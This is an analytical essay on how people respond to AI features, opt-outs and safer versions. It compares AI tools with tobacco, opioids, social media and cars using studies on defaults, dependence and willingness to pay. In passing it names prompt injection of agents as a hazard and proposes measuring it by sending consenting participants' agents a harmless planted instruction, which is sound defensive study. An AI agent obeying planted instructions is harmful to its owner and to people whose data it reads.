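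Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), wrote in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that "almost nobody used" Firefox's AI kill switch. About 1% of users turned AI off completely, and 3% turned off specific features, more often ones that felt like generative AI. The Next Web's *Firefox's AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* reports that Firefox has around 200 million monthly users, so 1% would still be about two million people.

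These figures suggest that most users are not desperate to get rid of AI. They are weaker evidence about whether users would give up a feature to avoid a hazard. The sidebar chatbot does little unless someone opens it, so people who distrust chatbots can ignore it, and Firefox translates pages on the user's own computer, which poses little risk to privacy. Many users have probably never seen the settings page. Enzor-DeMeo also warns against concluding that people love AI, and argues that being able to opt out matters even to people who never do. That is plausible, but he is the chief executive and has an interest in defending a new feature that hardly anyone used.

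People who dislike AI strongly enough may change products instead. DuckDuckGo said visits to its search page without AI features had tripled after Google announced an AI overhaul of its search engine in May 2026 (PC Gamer's *Traffic to DuckDuckGo's proudly 'No AI' search page has tripled* (2026)). CyberInsider's *DuckDuckGo sees 30% growth spike as Google forces AI on search* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's American app installs were 18.1% higher on average over six days than in the six days before. Without the starting number of visits, we can't tell how many people the tripling represents, and six days is too short to tell whether anyone stayed.

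When few people switch a feature off, that is weak evidence that they value it, and an experiment on Google search suggests why. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 American users of Google and Chrome install a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed the AI summaries that Google puts on many results pages and moved the other results up to fill the gap. This group searched as often as the people who still had the summaries and reported being just as satisfied. The participants generally didn't realize what the researchers had changed.

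So people can leave an AI feature on even if they would hardly miss it. If Google had put an off switch in its settings, perhaps 1% would have used it, and someone might have concluded that the other 99% valued the summaries. The summaries may still have saved people some effort that they didn't notice or report. In a third group, whose searches went to Google's conversational AI Mode, many people dropped out and a number tried to get around the extension. People resisted being forced to use a new interface much more than they missed the summaries.

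There seem to be no comparable public figures on how many people use private chat modes, opt out of training, turn on OpenAI's Lockdown Mode or choose Microsoft's plan without Copilot. Zou asked about temporary chats but published only a combined count of protections. Each company can see its own numbers and could easily fill this gap by publishing them.

### An experiment with real subscriptions

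To find out what people will give up for a safer version, researchers could sell them one. Suppose they worked with a company that charges $20 a month for a chatbot, and created a version with a binding promise that no person would read the conversations and no model would train on them. They would randomly assign new subscribers to one of three conditions:

- a switch in the settings that turns the protection on for free;
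- a choice between the two versions at sign-up, with nothing preselected and a surcharge of $0, $3 or $10, drawn at random, for the protected one;
- the protected version for everyone, at the usual price.

Half of each group would also read one accurate sentence at sign-up about what the company does with ordinary conversations.

The four explanations predict different results. If people have already weighed the hazard, they should take the free protection about equally often whether it is offered in the settings or at sign-up, and the sentence should have little effect. If they have misjudged the hazard or never considered it, the sentence should increase uptake. If sellers keep people in the bundle by hiding the way to opt out, uptake should be much higher at sign-up than in the settings. To test for a trap, the researchers would need to assign whole classes or workplaces, because a student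 may accept a less capable chatbot only if classmates have to use it too. For that test, the protected version would have to lack something useful, such as the memory of past conversations.

The experiment would need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

people, where *p* is the average uptake. Telling 10% from 13% takes 16 × 0.115 × 0.885 / 0.03², or about 1,800 people in each group. With five combinations of condition and price, each with and without the sentence, that makes ten groups and about 18,000 subscribers, which is a lot for a university but few for a company with millions of customers.

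The researchers should follow everyone for at least six months and, with permission, record which other chatbots they use and how sensitive their conversations are. Otherwise they could mistake a shift to other chatbots for a drop in risk, as happened when lower OxyContin misuse was counted as a success. They could also miss subscribers telling the protected version things they used to keep to themselves, which might mean that they felt safer without being safer. Leaks are too rare to measure in an experiment of this size, but for agents, researchers could send each participant a harmless planted instruction, with prior consent, and count how often the agent followed it.

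Companies may not want to test separating the feature from the hazard, since the result could show that many customers would leave a profitable bundle. Researchers could run parts of the test without them. Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension to change what people saw on Google without Google's help. A similar extension could turn off training for a random half of a chatbot's users, or show them the setting and let them decide.

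## How far AI resembles tobacco, opioids and social media

Much of the evidence on warnings and safer versions comes from cigarettes and opioids, and much of that on traps and self-control comes from social media. Each result applies to AI only if AI shares the features that produced it.

| | Cigarettes | Opioid painkillers | Social media | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to users | Enjoyment and relief from craving | Large for severe pain | Moderate, though many users wish everyone would quit | Large on average, very uneven |
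| Who bears the harm | Mostly smokers, some people nearby | Patients and people who misuse the pills | Users, and non-users who feel left out | Users, and the customers and contacts whose data an agent can read |
| Delay before harm | Decades for cancer | Minutes for an overdose, longer for addiction | Months or years, and disputed | Minutes for a stolen payment, years for lost skills |
| Dependence | Strong and physical | Strong and physical | Habit-forming for many | Some users report it; no recognized diagnosis |
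| Can researchers measure the dose? | Fairly well, from nicotine byproducts | Yes, in milligrams | Mostly as hours of use | Poorly, since hours of use say little about risk |
| Does the product change after adoption? | Very little | Very little | Constantly | Constantly |
| Safer substitute | E-cigarettes, nicotine patches | Other painkillers, for some patients | Few, since friends would have to move too | For some hazards, but not yet for prompt injection |

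The last column is the hardest to fill in because AI tools differ so much. A companion chatbot that someone talks to every night is much more like social media than an agent that pays invoices is. Comparing one hazard at a time makes more sense.

### Comparing the sellers

Many comparisons of AI with tobacco are about the companies rather than the products. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) likens technology companies' funding of research to the tobacco industry's. The tobacco companies' research council said in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the industry cited its grants in court as proof of social responsibility.

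Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Among those whose funding they could determine, 52% had received money directly from a large technology company. Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 58% had received such money, and 97% had some financial tie to a large technology company if graduate funding and past jobs count.

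The figure for all professors working on AI was also 58%, so this doesn't show that companies single out ethics researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla don't accuse the companies of intending to distort research. They point out that the tobacco industry's intentions became known only through lawsuits, and argue that money can bias researchers whatever the funder intends. They say they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. Research on the affect heuristic suggests this reaction could make AI seem more dangerous and less useful than it is.

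*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns of a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry facing regulation tries to delay it by making the evidence less clear. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the evidence that groups cite in public comments to American policymakers, and concluded that the risk comes from a few organizations that repeatedly cite their own work, not from industry as a whole. But public comments contain only what companies are willing to put in writing, and companies also lobby in private.

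*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to share what they knew only after decades of disease, so it favors earlier transparency about AI companies' internal risk assessments. *Brainrot* (2026) focuses more on the product, treating addiction and the loss of skills as neglected risks of AI. It calls for information campaigns and regulation like those earlier industries faced.

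Comparing AI companies with the sellers of tobacco, opioids and social media gives good reason to want independent checks on companies' own figures, such as Anthropic's on permission requests. The comparison is little help in predicting how a user will respond to a warning or a safer version.

### Comparisons with electricity, medicines and cars

Other writers prefer to compare AI with useful technologies that became safer as they spread. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Electricity killed people in its early years, and the public alarm led to safety rules, some of which electric companies fought in court. AI can also be compared with medicines, since doctors prescribe many that are dangerous. But an AI company can change its model overnight,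 unlike the fixed formula that a drug regulator approves.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport, where safety improved, and others to resemble social media, where it did not. They give two reasons for the difference. When a vehicle fails, it is fairly easy to trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, while researchers still disagree about what social media does to people. Transport has also had more than a century to develop standards, and in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's job.

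By their reasoning, an agent that sends money to a thief should be easier to fix than a chatbot that flatters its users, because the victim can see that the money is gone. They also wrote that AI had not yet spread quickly in tasks where mistakes are serious, which would give regulators time. That assumption looks less safe now that millions of people have set up an agent that can spend their money, within weeks of its launch.

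### What happened to deaths on the road

Cars became much safer while people drove far more, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2025).

| Year | Miles driven in the US (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 55 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1966 | 926 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1984 | 1,720 | 44,377 | 2.58 |
| 2023 | 3,247 | 40,901 | 1.26 |

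Congress authorized national safety standards for cars in 1966, and new cars had to have seat belts from 1968. Also in 1968, a federal appeals court ruled in *Larsen v. General Motors* that a carmaker could be liable when a bad design made crash injuries worse. In 1984, New York became the first state to require people to wear seat belts. At the 1966 death rate per mile, about 179,000 people would have died on American roads in 2023 instead of 41,000.

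Standards, belts and liability explain only part of this decline. The death rate fell by 77% between 1921 and 1966, before any of these measures, and by another 77% between 1966 and 2023. The earlier fall was faster, at 3.2% a year against 2.6%, and at that pace the rate would have reached about 0.85 by 2023. Better roads and more experienced drivers probably explain some of the early progress. But progress had stopped by the 1960s. The rate rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, then fell every year for the next ten years, though lower speed limits helped from 1974. National totals cannot separate the effect of liability from that of the standards.

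In 2024, 91.2% of people in front seats wore seat belts, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute that car insurers fund. Yet among drivers who died and whose belt use investigators could establish, 49% were not wearing one. These figures imply that unbelted drivers die at about ten times the rate of belted ones. Some of that gap must come from how they drive, since people who don't wear belts probably also speed and drink more. A belt takes away almost nothing that people want from a car, but states still had to pass laws to get people to wear one.

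Cars also show that safety can improve for buyers without improving for everyone else. Between 2009 and 2024, deaths among people in passenger vehicles fell 3% and pedestrian deaths rose 72%, while miles driven rose 11%, according to IIHS data. Similarly, a safeguard that protects an AI agent's owner from fraud might do nothing for the people whose emails the agent reads.

AI lacks two advantages that helped make cars safer. Road deaths are hard to miss, and the government has recorded them in an annual census since 1975. A stolen inbox may go unnoticed, and nobody seems to publish the nearest equivalent to deaths per mile, which would be successful attacks per million agent tasks. Attackers also adapt to new defenses, a problem that seat belt designers didn't have.

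### Dependence on chatbots

Neither of the main diagnostic manuals in psychiatry recognizes addiction to chatbots, although both include gambling disorder. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, distinguishes four patterns of use that people often confuse. Heavy use can be healthy. Problematic use causes distress or interferes with daily life. Dependence means frequent use and a felt need for the chatbot, but not necessarily a loss of control. Addiction involves loss of control, tolerance, withdrawal and continued use despite harm. A programmer who works with a chatbot eight hours a day is a heavy user but may not show any of the other three patterns.

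Most published rates of dependence or addiction come from questionnaires. Vasiliu cites a study in which 17% of Chinese adolescents qualified as dependent at first and 24% a semester later, and another in which 33% of 248 students in Zimbabwe showed addictive patterns. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a far lower figure from OpenAI, which found signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.5 million people for every billion users. The studies differ mostly in what they count. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers often used terms such as "addiction", "dependence" and "overreliance" interchangeably. Most of those studies surveyed people only once, and more than half covered university students.

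Some people clearly have trouble controlling their use of AI chatbots. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) collects users' own accounts of compulsive role-play, attachment to AI companions, and endless questioning that crowded out their responsibilities. These accounts don't show how common the problem is.

The resemblance looks weaker in experiments. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder, at five levels. For 23% of participants, "wanting" rose while "liking" fell, a pattern also seen in drug dependence. This is limited evidence of dependence, because "wanting" meant how sad people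 felt when conversations ended, and about a quarter of people would have shown the same pattern if both ratings had drifted at random. The comparison between chatbots is more informative, and there the warmer versions produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, or about four percentage points. Unlike with nicotine, attachment peaked at moderate warmth and was lower at the highest level. Four weeks with a warm chatbot brought no detectable improvement in emotional or social health.

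In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. Among those who answered a survey four weeks later, 22% had kept using the chatbot after the study ended, while 62% had kept playing the word games.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 ChatGPT users who were willing to stop for $40 a week. They asked about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. At least 70% of the two-week group complied fully, which would be surprising if addiction were widespread, though anyone who couldn't bear to stop would not have signed up. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, who also saw more people in person. Their mood and working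 hours did not detectably change. The effect on loneliness was small and may partly reflect participants' expectation that giving up AI would make them feel better.

This effect did not depend on how much time people spent with AI each day, but those who had held an account for longer benefited more from stopping. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) also found that young adults' sense of their own dependence did not match time-based measures. A limit on hours may therefore be a poor safeguard, even if it is the easiest to build.

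### What users say AI is worth

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly drawn sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user would need $124.50 and the median user about $11. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raised the total to $183 billion in July because there were more users, although the value per user had fallen slightly.

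The gap between $124.50 and $11 means that a minority values AI very highly, while half of users would give it up for a month for $11 or less. These were hypothetical offers, and a high price doesn't always indicate benefit, since a smoker would also want a lot of money to quit. The question was also about giving up AI while everyone else kept it, which can hide a trap where people use a product they would rather nobody had, as it did with TikTok. The total also leaves out lost expertise and harm to others. Still, 83% of respondents used AI to look things up and 55% for practical guidance, and craving and rivalry probably don't explain all the value they place on those uses.

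### Which findings should hold for AI

The findings on defaults depend least on the product, because people can stick with a default even when the product isn't addictive and its harms aren't delayed. The findings should therefore apply to most AI settings, though less to those that keep interrupting people. Unlike cigarette companies, which can't alter a pack they have already sold, AI companies can also change a default for millions of existing users at once.

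Picture warnings on cigarettes reach people who handle the pack many times a day, already know that smoking is dangerous, and in many cases want to quit. Most AI users don't seem to want to quit, and many don't know basic facts such as whether their chats train models. They are therefore likely to learn more than smokers from plain information and to respond less to frightening pictures. The letters to doctors about patients who had died are a better model for warning managers who approve agents, because in both cases someone other than the decision-maker bears most of the harm. Similar letters to managers would work only if the company found out about the harm. Warnings about AI can also go out of date, since an update may fix the flaw they describe or add a new one.

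OxyContin's reformulation backfired because many users wanted what made the drug dangerous and could get something worse. The same could happen with companion chatbots, but not with prompt injection, which users don't want. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, some users reacted with grief and anger, according to research that Vasiliu describes, and such users can find an app with fewer safeguards in minutes. Smokers of light cigarettes compensated because they craved nicotine, so users of a safer AI agent may compensate less.

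A competition trap can form without dependence if a product's spread makes life worse for people who don't use it. People who don't use TikTok are left out of conversations, and AI can put non-users at a disadvantage wherever people are ranked against each other. The findings should apply to school essays and job applications, and perhaps to companies competing on cost. They should not apply to holiday planning, because one person's AI agent doesn't make a neighbor's trip worse unless both people's agents are trying to buy the same concert tickets.
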